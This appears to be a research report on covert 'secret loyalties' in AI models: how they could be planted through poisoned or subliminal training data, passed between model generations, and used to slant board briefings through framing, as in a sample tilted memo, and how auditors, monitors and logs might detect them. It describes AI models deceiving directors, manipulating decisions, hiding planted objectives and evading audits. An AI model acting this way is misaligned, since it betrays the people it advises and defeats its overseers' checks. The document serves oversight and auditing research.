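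A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and Δ_S the change in the student's weights during one small step of learning to imitate the teacher. To a first approximation, Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0, which means that imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it closer, whatever the data is about. If the two models start with different weights, the same data moves the student in a direction that may be unrelated to the trait. The proof covers only one small step, so it does not guarantee the experimental results for a full training run.

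Whether a new model inherits a hidden trait from an older version therefore depends largely on how the company makes the new model. If the company gives an existing base model further training, the older version's output could carry the trait into the new one. If it trains a new base model from scratch, the trait is much less likely to spread this way. Companies seldom disclose which they have done. Using a new base model does not protect against training data that openly favours someone, because any model can learn from what the text says.

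A later paper, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), found that small changes such as rewording the prompts were usually enough to suppress the effect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) adapted the effect into a deliberate attack that worked across different models and that filtering the data did not stop. The two results are compatible, since accidental transfer can be easy to disrupt even if a deliberate attack is harder to disrupt. On this evidence, a loyalty is more likely to spread deliberately than by accident. However, the experiments of Cloud and colleagues involved favourite animals and general misalignment, which are much simpler than a lasting disposition to serve a particular person.

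### The builder and the product

Suppose an AI research agent helps build a model for customers, and an outside reviewer examines only the customer model and finds no covert loyalty. The agent may have no loyalty either. It is also possible that the agent's loyalty did not carry over to the customer model, that later safety training removed it from that model, or that the reviewer missed it. In those last three cases, the agent is still loyal and is probably already working on the next model.

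A reviewer who examined the agent could compare the code and data it produced with what people had asked for. A reviewer who has only the finished model must trace its behaviour back to one influence among many. Forethought wants companies to keep a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into a model, which would make this tracing easier. The proposal's author suspects that frontier companies currently do little more against this threat than audit the trained model.

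Released models give an incomplete picture even of capability, which is easier to observe than a covert loyalty. Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, and Infobae reports that it was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. If outsiders can misjudge a company's rate of progress by looking only at its products, they can easily miss a loyalty in its unreleased models.

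Examining the research agent is a worthwhile addition to a release review but a poor replacement for it. In a variant of case A, an infiltrator could plant a loyalty directly in the customer model, and even a thorough examination of the research agent would find nothing. It would also miss whatever the released model's many users might notice.

### What repeated review adds

An example with invented numbers shows how much could depend on reviewing internal models. Suppose a company trains eight generations of a model, each helping to build the next, and releases only the fourth and the eighth. Someone plants a loyalty in the first, and every later generation inherits it. Each review has a 30% chance of finding it.

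If the reviews are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make another more likely, the probability that at least one of *n* reviews finds the loyalty is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. This is 94% for reviews of all eight generations and 51% for reviews of only the two released ones. If the company releases nothing and outsiders review only released models, the probability is zero.

Examining every model also allows earlier detection. By the fourth generation, a reviewer who had done so would have found the loyalty 76% of the time. A reviewer who waited for the first release would have had a single 30% chance of finding it, after loyal models had helped to build three successors.

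A developer can plausibly train more generations of models than it releases. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had finished between July and October 2026. A reviewer who waited for releases would have been three models behind, though the article doesn't establish that each model built the next or that Anthropic will never release them.

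Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. If the same team runs the same tests on eight similar models, whatever fooled the team the first time will probably fool it again. Suppose the team's method always misses half of all loyalties and finds the other half 60% of the time. A single review still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but repeating it helps much less. If every review gave the same result as the first, repeating it wouldn't help at all.

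| Models reviewed | Independent reviews | Method can't find half of all loyalties | Every review gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The two released models | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| All eight models | 94% | 50% | 30% |

In the middle case, reviewing six more models raises the chance of finding the loyalty by only eight percentage points. Adding a second team with unrelated blind spots would help more. If two such teams, each with a 30% chance, reviewed one model each, they would find the loyalty 51% of the time, slightly more often than one team that reviewed all eight. Black-box audits have mostly failed to find narrow loyalties, so repeating them on every generation could be expensive and achieve little.

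More reviews also mean more false alarms. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, and these errors were independent, eight reviews would produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time, compared with 10% for two. A company that had to stop its research after every false alarm could fairly object.

### If the loyalty fades

The example also assumes perfect inheritance, which is unlikely. Each generation goes through new training, perhaps on a new base model, and a loyalty could weaken or disappear at any point. If each generation had an 80% chance of inheriting the loyalty from the one before, and a lost loyalty never returned, it would survive to the eighth generation only 21% of the time.

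This suggests a smaller long-term danger, and it makes Forethought's chain of loyal successors look less likely unless a model actively works to preserve the loyalty. But imperfect inheritance also makes release reviews less useful, because the loyalty may be gone by the time a model is reviewed. With independent reviews, examining all eight models would find it 68% of the time, while examining only the fourth and eighth would find it 20%. In many of the missed cases, loyal models would have worked inside the company for two or three generations before clean ones replaced them. In that time, the loyal models could still have leaked secrets to a foreign state or steered computing power towards the chief executive's projects.

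### People still direct the research

Both companies stress that people are in charge. OpenAI says its staff choose what to research and which results to follow up, and still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents write. Anthropic finds that Claude is much worse than people at choosing goals, though it is good at carrying out well-specified experiments.

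This is a real obstacle to a loyal agent changing what the company works on, but less of an obstacle to the routes described above, which depend on details that people leave to AI agents. A researcher might ask for 50,000 examples of good advice to managers, check 30 of them, and train the next model on the rest. The researcher set the goal and can stop the project at any time, but has not read the other 49,970 examples.

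Automated monitoring covers some of this gap. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and Mint reports that every action they took went through an automated monitor first. The monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system looks for behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but staff review very few of the records it flags. A monitor can detect an attempt to steal a password fairly easily, but a slight preference for one executive in a set of training examples is harder to detect because each example may be acceptable on its own.

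Staff also have less contact with one another's work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours. This probably saves a lot of time, but it also means fewer chances for a colleague who might have asked why a training run was behaving strangely.

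### How strong is the feedback loop?

Forethought's scenario depends on a strong feedback loop, in which better models do more of the research and so produce even better models. Evidence from 2026 shows a partial loop. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and perhaps computing power, to become the main bottlenecks.

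METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, where AI builds its own successors without people, less than a year away. That is a long way to extrapolate from an estimate that ranges from 1.3 to 3, and METR notes that its measure covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

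However, a loyalty could spread without a strong feedback loop. It needs only enough influence over each new model to carry over, and models could have that influence even at a company that improves them slowly, if they write most of the training data. Faster progress mainly leaves less time to find the loyalty. If METR's central estimate is right, a reviewer who visits Anthropic once a year now has about two years' worth of change to examine each time.

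## How a loyalty could work through strategy and executive advice

A model can also serve its principal by influencing the people who run the company, without altering any later model. In case C, an advisory model slants board papers in favour of the chief executive, which it can do even if every sentence in them is true.

### What leaders already use

In one public example, the Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg was building an AI agent to help with his duties as Meta's chief executive, according to Business Today (2026). The report was based on one person familiar with the project. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s CEO is developing a personal AI assistant to handle executive duties* (2026), the agent was still in development but already gave Zuckerberg data faster than the normal chain of command would.

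Meta's staff have similar tools. The Hans India's *Zuckerberg Tests AI ‘CEO Agent’ as Meta Deepens Artificial Intelligence Push* describes Second Brain, a tool an employee built with Anthropic's Claude that answers complex questions about large collections of project documents. People inside Meta have compared it to an AI chief of staff. Another tool, My Claw, can read a user's chats and work documents and talk to colleagues, or to their agents, on the user's behalf. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast, "I think with AI and work with my colleagues", which Stix and colleagues cite as a sign of AI use at the highest levels.

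These accounts show leaders at two large companies using AI to gather information and think problems through. They don't establish whether a model ranks options or drafts papers for either company's board, and none of them involves a covert loyalty.

### From the documents to the board paper

Suppose a chief executive's office asks a model to turn 300 internal documents into a four-page paper for the board. The model first has to decide which documents matter. If it relies on 20 of them, its choice of those 20 can slant the paper, and few directors will read the other 280.

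The model then summarises what it has chosen. Even without a loyalty, this step often changes the impression a text gives. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the sentiment of source texts and models' summaries, and found that the framing changed in 21.86% of cases on average. In another 5.94%, the summary relied disproportionately on the beginning of the source. A loyal model's deliberate slant would therefore look like a common fault.

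A disloyal model could also influence a decision through the options it presents. An investor who wants a say in the company could get a full board seat, a seat that expires after two years, or a non-voting observer at meetings. If the model's briefing offers only a full seat or nothing, a cautious director is more likely to choose nothing. The model could also slant how it ranks the options, and here too models have leanings that nobody is known to have planted. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) examined models' open-ended advice on investments, careers and startups. AI featured prominently in most of the models' lists and usually came first when it appeared.

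Finally, the model drafts the paper and tidies other people's changes. A company lawyer might add a careful warning and ask the model only to correct the grammar. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models given this kind of instruction still significantly changed the meaning of essays. Unless the lawyer rereads the final version, the warning may reach the board weakened.

### One decision, two briefings

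Imagine an AI developer that needs $3 billion. An investor will provide it in return for shares and a seat on the seven-member board. The chief executive doesn't want the investor's nominee asking questions, but hasn't told the directors this.

The model has six facts to work with. Three favour giving the investor's nominee a board seat: the money would cover 14 months of computing costs, the nominee has chaired the audit committees of two public companies, and only two current directors are independent of management. Three count against it: the investor owns 4% of a competitor, the nominee would learn about the company's research plans, and a bank has offered to lend the same sum at 9% interest without requiring a board seat.

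A model with no loyalty might write this:

> The investor's $3 billion would cover 14 months of computing costs. Its nominee has chaired the audit committees of two public companies and would join a board on which two of seven directors are independent of management. The investor owns 4% of a competitor, and the nominee would learn about our research plans. A bank would lend the same sum at 9% interest, or $270 million a year, without taking a board seat.

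A model loyal to the chief executive might write this:

> The investor owns part of one of our competitors, and its nominee would learn about our research plans. A bank would lend us the full $3 billion on commercial terms, and the board would stay as it is. The investor's money would cover 14 months of computing costs. Its nominee has audit experience and would join two existing directors who are independent of management.

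Both briefings contain all six facts. The second, however, puts the objections first, describes the 4% stake as part-ownership, and leaves out the cost of the loan. Its phrase "two existing directors" also makes the board sound independent already. If anyone complained, the chief executive could reply that the first briefing isn't perfectly neutral either, because it opens with the investor's money, and that any briefing has to put something first.

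Current models write this way with very little prompting. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 models and model settings on 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. The models wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The instructions stated the goal but did not tell the model to mislead anyone.

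The models mostly changed the order and wording of facts and rarely left any out. Another model measured the wording by scoring each mention of a fact as 1 if it favoured the institution's goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. With a goal in the prompt, GPT-5.4's average rose by 0.20, as if one mention in five had moved from neutral to favourable, and DeepSeek v4's average in reasoning mode rose by 0.30. A director who checked only that every fact was present would have missed most of these changes.

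Giannouris and colleagues put the goal in the prompt and scored the model's text, but didn't test readers. Their results show that a one-sentence instruction can produce the kind of tilt in case C, but not that someone could reliably train the same tendency into a model or that directors would vote differently.

### Why the secrecy matters

If the chief executive had signed the second briefing, directors could have allowed for the chief executive's interest in the outcome. Crawford and Sobel published a standard economic model of advice from an interested party in 1982, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) applies it to language models. An adviser observes the true state of affairs, represented by a number ω between 0 and 1, and sends a message that the listener can't verify. The listener then chooses an action, *a*, and wants it to be as close as possible to ω. The adviser wants it close to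 ω + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias.

When *b* is zero, the adviser can tell the truth and the listener can believe it. When the listener knows that *b* is larger, the listener has reason to discount the message, so it becomes less informative.

Suppose the strength of the case against the board seat is 0.4, and a model with a bias of 0.2 reports it as 0.6. Directors who know about the bias will discount that figure, but those who think the model is neutral will accept it, as the chief executive wanted. Because the board seat is a yes-or-no decision, a bias of this size would affect the outcome only if it led enough directors to vote no.

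### Does tilted advice change decisions?

Experiments on shoppers are good evidence that hidden steering can work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants chose one. Only slightly more, 26.8%, did so when a chatbot placed those books first but described them neutrally.

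The chatbot's wording made a much larger difference. When the researchers told it to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. When they also told it to hide what it was doing, the share fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias. If this carries over to board papers, the phrasing of the second briefing is a bigger problem than its order.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems with one good option and three harmful ones. Some talked to a neutral AI adviser and others to one with a hidden agenda. On financial questions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative adviser and 28.3% with the neutral one. The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Teaching the manipulative adviser established psychological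 tactics added little to its effect. Most participants found the manipulative advisers helpful, including 87% of those who got financial advice from the version without the added tactics.

The largest of these studies tested open argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved ratings 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped to choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

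The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

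In the last experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

### From shoppers and voters to directors

None of these experiments tested company directors. A director has more at stake than someone choosing a free e-book, usually knows more about the subject, and can argue with colleagues before voting. Knowledge helped a little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

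A four-page limit on board papers removes much of the AI's advantage in volume, but a director who spends an hour asking the company's assistant about the investor restores it.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, studied something closer to professional decisions. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and collected 939 answers to medical licensing questions, before and after the participants read an AI's analysis. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, so honest advice helped overall. When the model was wrong, participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time. That is far less than the shift among shoppers, but the AI's analyses weren't meant to mislead anyone.

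Expertise may not protect people from the influence of an AI's recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps users test hypotheses, in an experiment with 290 people. Both groups performed equally well, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before they reached a judgement, and experts were as susceptible as novices. A board paper that opens with "management recommends" could have a similar effect, whoever wrote it.

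Time offers limited protection, because a decision can outlast the persuasion that led to it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a board can vote on the same day it discusses a paper, and its decision remains in force after the directors have forgotten the arguments.

A small effect on each director can add up to a larger effect on the board's decision. Suppose each of seven directors independently has a 55% chance of supporting the investor's seat. The chance of a majority is then 61%. If a tilted paper lowers each director's chance to 50%, the chance of a majority also falls to 50%. But if each director started at 90%, the same five-point drop would lower the chance of a majority only from 99.7% to 98.8%. These figures are invented, but they show why a loyal adviser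 would be most useful in close decisions. A tilt is also hardest to prove in those decisions, because a reasonable board could have gone either way.

### A better adviser for a few people

A small group could also gain power from an adviser that has no covert loyalty. Stix and colleagues point out that a company might give only its leaders access to its best internal system, and might exclude even the board. In their hypothetical scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the company's next-generation system. They may begin with legitimate work and gradually turn to personal goals. The group needs few human helpers because the system can write persuasive material, predict people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes.

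Outsiders might notice nothing if the company improves its AI rapidly through better software alone, because it wouldn't have to buy the extra hardware that would normally reveal what it was doing. In one scenario, governments come to depend on the company's advice, and its leaders gain political influence without planning to. In another, they deliberately seize power.

In the board-seat example, the chief executive could use an adviser more capable than the directors' own assistants to predict how each director will vote, rehearse replies to their objections and look for weaknesses in the investor's proposal. The adviser and the assistants might all be honest, in which case a reviewer looking for a covert loyalty would correctly find none.

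Wider access would help with this problem, but it could make disloyal advice more harmful, since every director would then read advice slanted the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues draw a similar distinction for persuasion. Influence may go to whoever can use the best systems, but it may also go to the companies that build those systems and decide which positions they will argue for. Those companies would keep that influence even if everyone had equal access.

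The scenario's most extreme outcomes, like Forethought's coup argument, assume AI that surpasses top human experts. The persuasion experiments support part of that assumption, for text conversations between strangers. They don't show that AI gives better strategic advice than a good human team, and a chief executive with excellent advice still needs the directors' votes.

### Ordinary checks on advice

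The safeguards companies already have against bad advice to the board work best when information reaches directors through different people, any of whom might notice a problem. If one model prepares everyone's material, the board can appear to have several sources when it has only one.

Directors generally have a duty to inform themselves before they decide and to act in the company's interests. A chief executive who ordered the tilt would very likely breach that duty, but someone would have to discover the breach before anyone could act on it. The misled directors may have done nothing wrong. Delaware law, which governs many American companies, generally protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers.

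Directors can also ask questions, and some evidence suggests this helps. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents with undisclosed motives steered a decision about who would work on which task. When another participant pressed them for their reasons, 34% revealed the personal preference behind their choice, compared with 18% when nobody asked. Misdirection fell from 52% of agents to 41%, but false claims rose from 13% to 30%. The result is mixed, though a false claim at least gives a director something to check. The check fails if management passes the question to the same model and the director accepts its answer.

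Independent lawyers can ask for the bank's offer and the investor's draft contract, and they don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs. But they usually start with documents the company selects. If the model picked those documents, the lawyers may give a careful opinion based on an incomplete file. They might also see no legal problem with the second briefing, since nothing in it is false.

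A rival adviser could be a consultant or a model from another developer. Either could compare the briefing with the original documents and notice that the loan's interest rate is missing. This check works poorly if the rival sees only the briefing. A second copy of the company's own model would not help, because it could share the loyalty. An AI developer may also have good security reasons not to give its research plans to a competitor's model, which makes a separate adviser harder to arrange than at most companies.

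To let an investigator reconstruct what happened, retained records should include the system prompt, the documents the model searched, the options it discarded and each draft of the paper. If case C came from one sentence in the prompt, the investigator could find it in the log within minutes. A loyalty that came from training would leave no such sentence, so the investigator would have to compare many papers with their sources to find a statistical pattern. The logs also need an owner whom the chief executive can't dismiss. If the board asked the company's model to summarize the logs, it would be relying on the adviser it was trying to check.

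## What a reviewer would need to find a covert loyalty

Most of the evidence about a covert loyalty in an internal model would be private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders can't properly audit a leading AI company from public information, and they want audits to cover internal deployment as well as products. In their plan, auditors could interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, governance records and the company's use of computing power.

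A reviewer looking for a covert loyalty could draw on conversations with the model, its training data, its weights and activations (the numbers a network computes while it handles a request), records of its training, and logs of real internal use. The developer controls all of these, including the conversations.

### Talking to the model

Black-box access lets a reviewer send inputs to a model and read its outputs, without seeing its weights, activations or training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* is the most direct test of what an auditor can find this way. Lamerton and Roger worked with the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model. Each had a planted loyalty to one politician, whom the paper doesn't name. If a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in the politician's favour, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence.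 Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

At all three model sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to trigger it. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations that lacked the activating condition, and in at most one in 100 about a different politician. An auditor therefore had a real loyalty to find, but it affected only a small part of the model's behaviour.

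Lamerton and Roger tested what auditors could find at five levels of prior knowledge. The table shows how often the model admitted the loyalty or displayed it. Each figure covers 150 answers.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Original models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
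| 3 | As level 2, plus the activating condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 5 | The condition, the name and the behaviour | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

The auditors used five methods. They questioned the model directly, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of a supposedly private note, gave it raw text to continue, and let it write both sides of the conversation. None of these worked at levels 1 to 3. Knowing what triggered the loyalty did not help without the name. When the auditors had the name, their best result was 17%, from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model.

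At level 4, the auditors got between five and nine revealing answers from each loyal model and none from the originals, but Lamerton and Roger could recognise those answers because they knew what the loyalty was. Across all the audits, an AI judge flagged 106 answers, of which a check by hand confirmed only 71. Models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives, so a real auditor at level 4 would struggle to tell whether a model was revealing a real loyalty or making one up.

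Longer conversations were little better at exposing the loyalties. Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and plays them out with a model over many turns, audited each model 20 times at each level of knowledge. Its scores for the loyal models and the originals barely differed until level 5, which assumes more knowledge than Lamerton and Roger consider realistic.

### Reading the training data

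The same researchers had more success when they looked at the training data. They gave an AI monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 random conversations from a training set and asked it to rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5, without mentioning loyalties or politicians. When 12.5% of the data consisted of planted examples, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were planted, and at 3.125%, one of the three was. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

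These numbers are very small. They also measure how many of the flagged conversations were planted, rather than how many of the planted ones the monitor flagged. A random 100 from the first set would contain about 12 planted conversations, so fewer than half of those got the top rating. More importantly, the monitor might do worse on a subtler loyalty, since encouragement of political violence stands out in a training set. Lamerton and Roger also acknowledge that an attacker might use subliminal learning to evade this kind of monitoring.

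A reviewer would also have to know that the training data is complete. If someone at the company removed 2,000 conversations before handing the data over, the rest would look clean. One remedy is to compute a digital fingerprint of every file when training begins and store the fingerprints outside the company, so that a reviewer could detect a later substitution. Even complete training data would not show a loyalty that came from one line in a system prompt.

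### Looking inside the model

A reviewer who has the weights can run the model independently, record its activations, and compare it with earlier versions. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one such comparison. Extra training changes a model's weights mostly along one dominant direction, and an auditor can isolate the implanted behaviour by isolating that direction. The method requires the weights of both the finished model and the model it was trained from, which a developer guards closely because anyone who copies them has the product.

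In an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three teams had the model's weights and training data and found the objective, while the fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. This is good evidence that deeper access helps reviewers find hidden objectives, although it comes from one model and four teams.

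*AuditBench*, a larger successor, complicates the result. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

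The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier targets, but did slightly worse than chat on the versions trained most strongly against confession. On the hardest group, average success was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than about two percentage points.

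The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers shows how such a loyalty can be detected. Chatting with the model rarely uncovered it, and no tool that used activations helped. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up by posing as staff from different companies and comparing the replies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

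Activations were more useful for finding a hidden hostility to AI regulation. On one version of the model, chat revealed it in one of 16 runs, and a tool that describes activations in words raised this to 14. Two black-box tools reached 15.

Reviewers may still need the weights despite these results. The agent often ignored a useful tool or chased false leads from a poor one, and an experienced team with several weeks might use the same tools better. The most successful black-box tools also require the reviewer to write part of the model's answer or bypass the chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A developer could refuse both and still claim to have given black-box access.

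AuditBench is also easier than a real review in that every model in it has something to find, whereas most real models presumably have no planted loyalty. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an opposing team tried to fool the auditors about what its models could do. The auditors judged only one of five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With more access, they judged two of five correctly.

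These rates are hard to extrapolate to a frontier model. The largest model in the loyalty study had 32 billion parameters, and a more capable model might conceal a loyalty better. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, narrow training like that in these experiments changes a small and readable part of a network, which could make their models easier to audit than a model whose behaviour developed more diffusely. A broad loyalty would give auditors more chances to see it, but the model might also choose to act on it only at certain times. Lamerton and Roger tested no tools that use weights or activations. In their conference abstract, they describe those tools and data monitoring as likely necessary complements to black-box tests.

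### Training records and logs of real use

A test can show that a model favours someone, but a reviewer needs training records to find out who arranged it. Those records should show who started each training run, which data and code it used, how much computing power it took, who approved it, and what staff told the AI agents that carried it out. A six-hour run that nobody can explain would be worth asking about.

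Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, places most weight on monitoring the instructions given to AI agents. He expects an attacker to have an automated researcher do the technical work, and the attacker would then have to instruct it in ordinary language at some point. Human messages should be easier to monitor than the work of a very capable AI. He also suggests that defenders could carry out the attacker's procedure themselves to learn what traces it leaves, although he calls success possible rather than likely. Neither method helps much if the chief executive gives the order aloud to a trusted engineer who does the work by hand.

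Logs of real internal use show what the AI system did with its actual prompt, tools and permissions. They are valuable partly because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. A reviewer learns more from work that the model had no reason to think was a test.

Companies have good reasons to be careful with these logs, which contain research plans, security details and employees' private conversations. Brundage and colleagues propose that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI summarize material that the company can't share directly.

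### Changing only the name

Suppose a reviewer suspects that the advisory model in case C favours the chief executive, Ms Hale. The reviewer writes several hundred requests for advice on finely balanced proposals and sends each to the model twice, changing only the proposal's sponsor, who is Hale in one version and another executive, Ms Reed, in the other. A model that ignores the name should recommend the proposals equally often for both sponsors, say half the time.

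If the model recommends 60% of Hale's proposals and 50% of Reed's, the number of requests the reviewer needs for each name is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the reviewer an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more requests.

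| Favourable advice for Hale (50% for Reed) | Requests needed for each name |
|---|---|
| 70% | 91 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 52% | about 9,800 |

The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Because each request has an answer in both sets, a reviewer who compares the answers pair by pair often needs fewer requests.

Lamerton and Roger tried a version of this on their 7-billion-parameter model. When the auditor knew everything about the loyalty, 18% of answers revealed it for the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% when the auditor substituted one of four others. With only 50 answers for the right politician, the uncertainty ranges overlapped. A separate test with Petri, in which the auditor knew the politician's name but not the activating condition, showed no meaningful difference between politicians.

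The activating condition can therefore defeat a name-swap test. Suppose one in 1,000 random requests meets the condition. The chance that at least one of *n* requests meets it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 requests. But one such request gives the reviewer only one odd answer, which the company could easily dismiss. To meet the condition 385 times for each name, the reviewer would need about 385,000 requests per name.

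Logs make this more manageable. If an internal assistant handles 50,000 requests a day and real work meets the condition just as rarely, the condition still comes up about 50 times a day. It may well come up more often, since whoever planted the loyalty presumably wanted it to take effect. The reviewer could take real requests from the logs, change the names and run them again. The reviewer should also vary Hale's job title and account, since a loyalty might depend on those too.

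All of this assumes that the reviewer has a name to test. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials in several countries and the leaders of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider who can reach the training systems. He considers either number small enough to test. Lamerton and Roger are less hopeful, because an auditor has to test each name with each plausible activating condition. At the 20 conversations they used per combination, testing 25 names with 100 conditions would take 50,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 names would take four million.

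Testing many names also produces false alarms. If a reviewer ran 25 independent tests on a model with no loyalty, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 72% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold can bring the overall risk back to about 5%, but the reviewer would then need about 760 requests per name instead of 385.

A clear difference would still need explaining, because models can favour their own makers without anyone having planted the tendency. The reviewer should therefore compare how the model treats Hale with how it treats other well-known chief executives, and also test the version of the model from before the suspicious training run. If the preference first appears after that run, the reviewer has much more reason to examine the training records.

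### Is it the same model?

An auditor's finding applies to the system the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its use can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

This is harder to enforce inside a company, where different teams may use different prompts. Suppose the reviewer tests version 14 with the standard prompt, while the chief executive's office uses version 14 with one extra sentence in the prompt. The reviewer would have examined the wrong system, even though a fingerprint of the weights would match.

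Unannounced checks of the system staff are using would help, provided the reviewer chooses which office to check. Continuous monitoring would be better, though a developer might reasonably worry about giving an outsider a permanent view of its research.

### When the suspect controls the evidence

In cases B and C, the chief executive may be able to choose the reviewer, set the dates, select the data and decide who gives interviews. If the chief executive worked without monitoring, some of the evidence may never have existed.

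Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. Level 1 is the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. Neither level 3 nor level 4 was technically and organisationally feasible when the paper came out in January 2026, so on that assessment no audit available then could rule out such deception.

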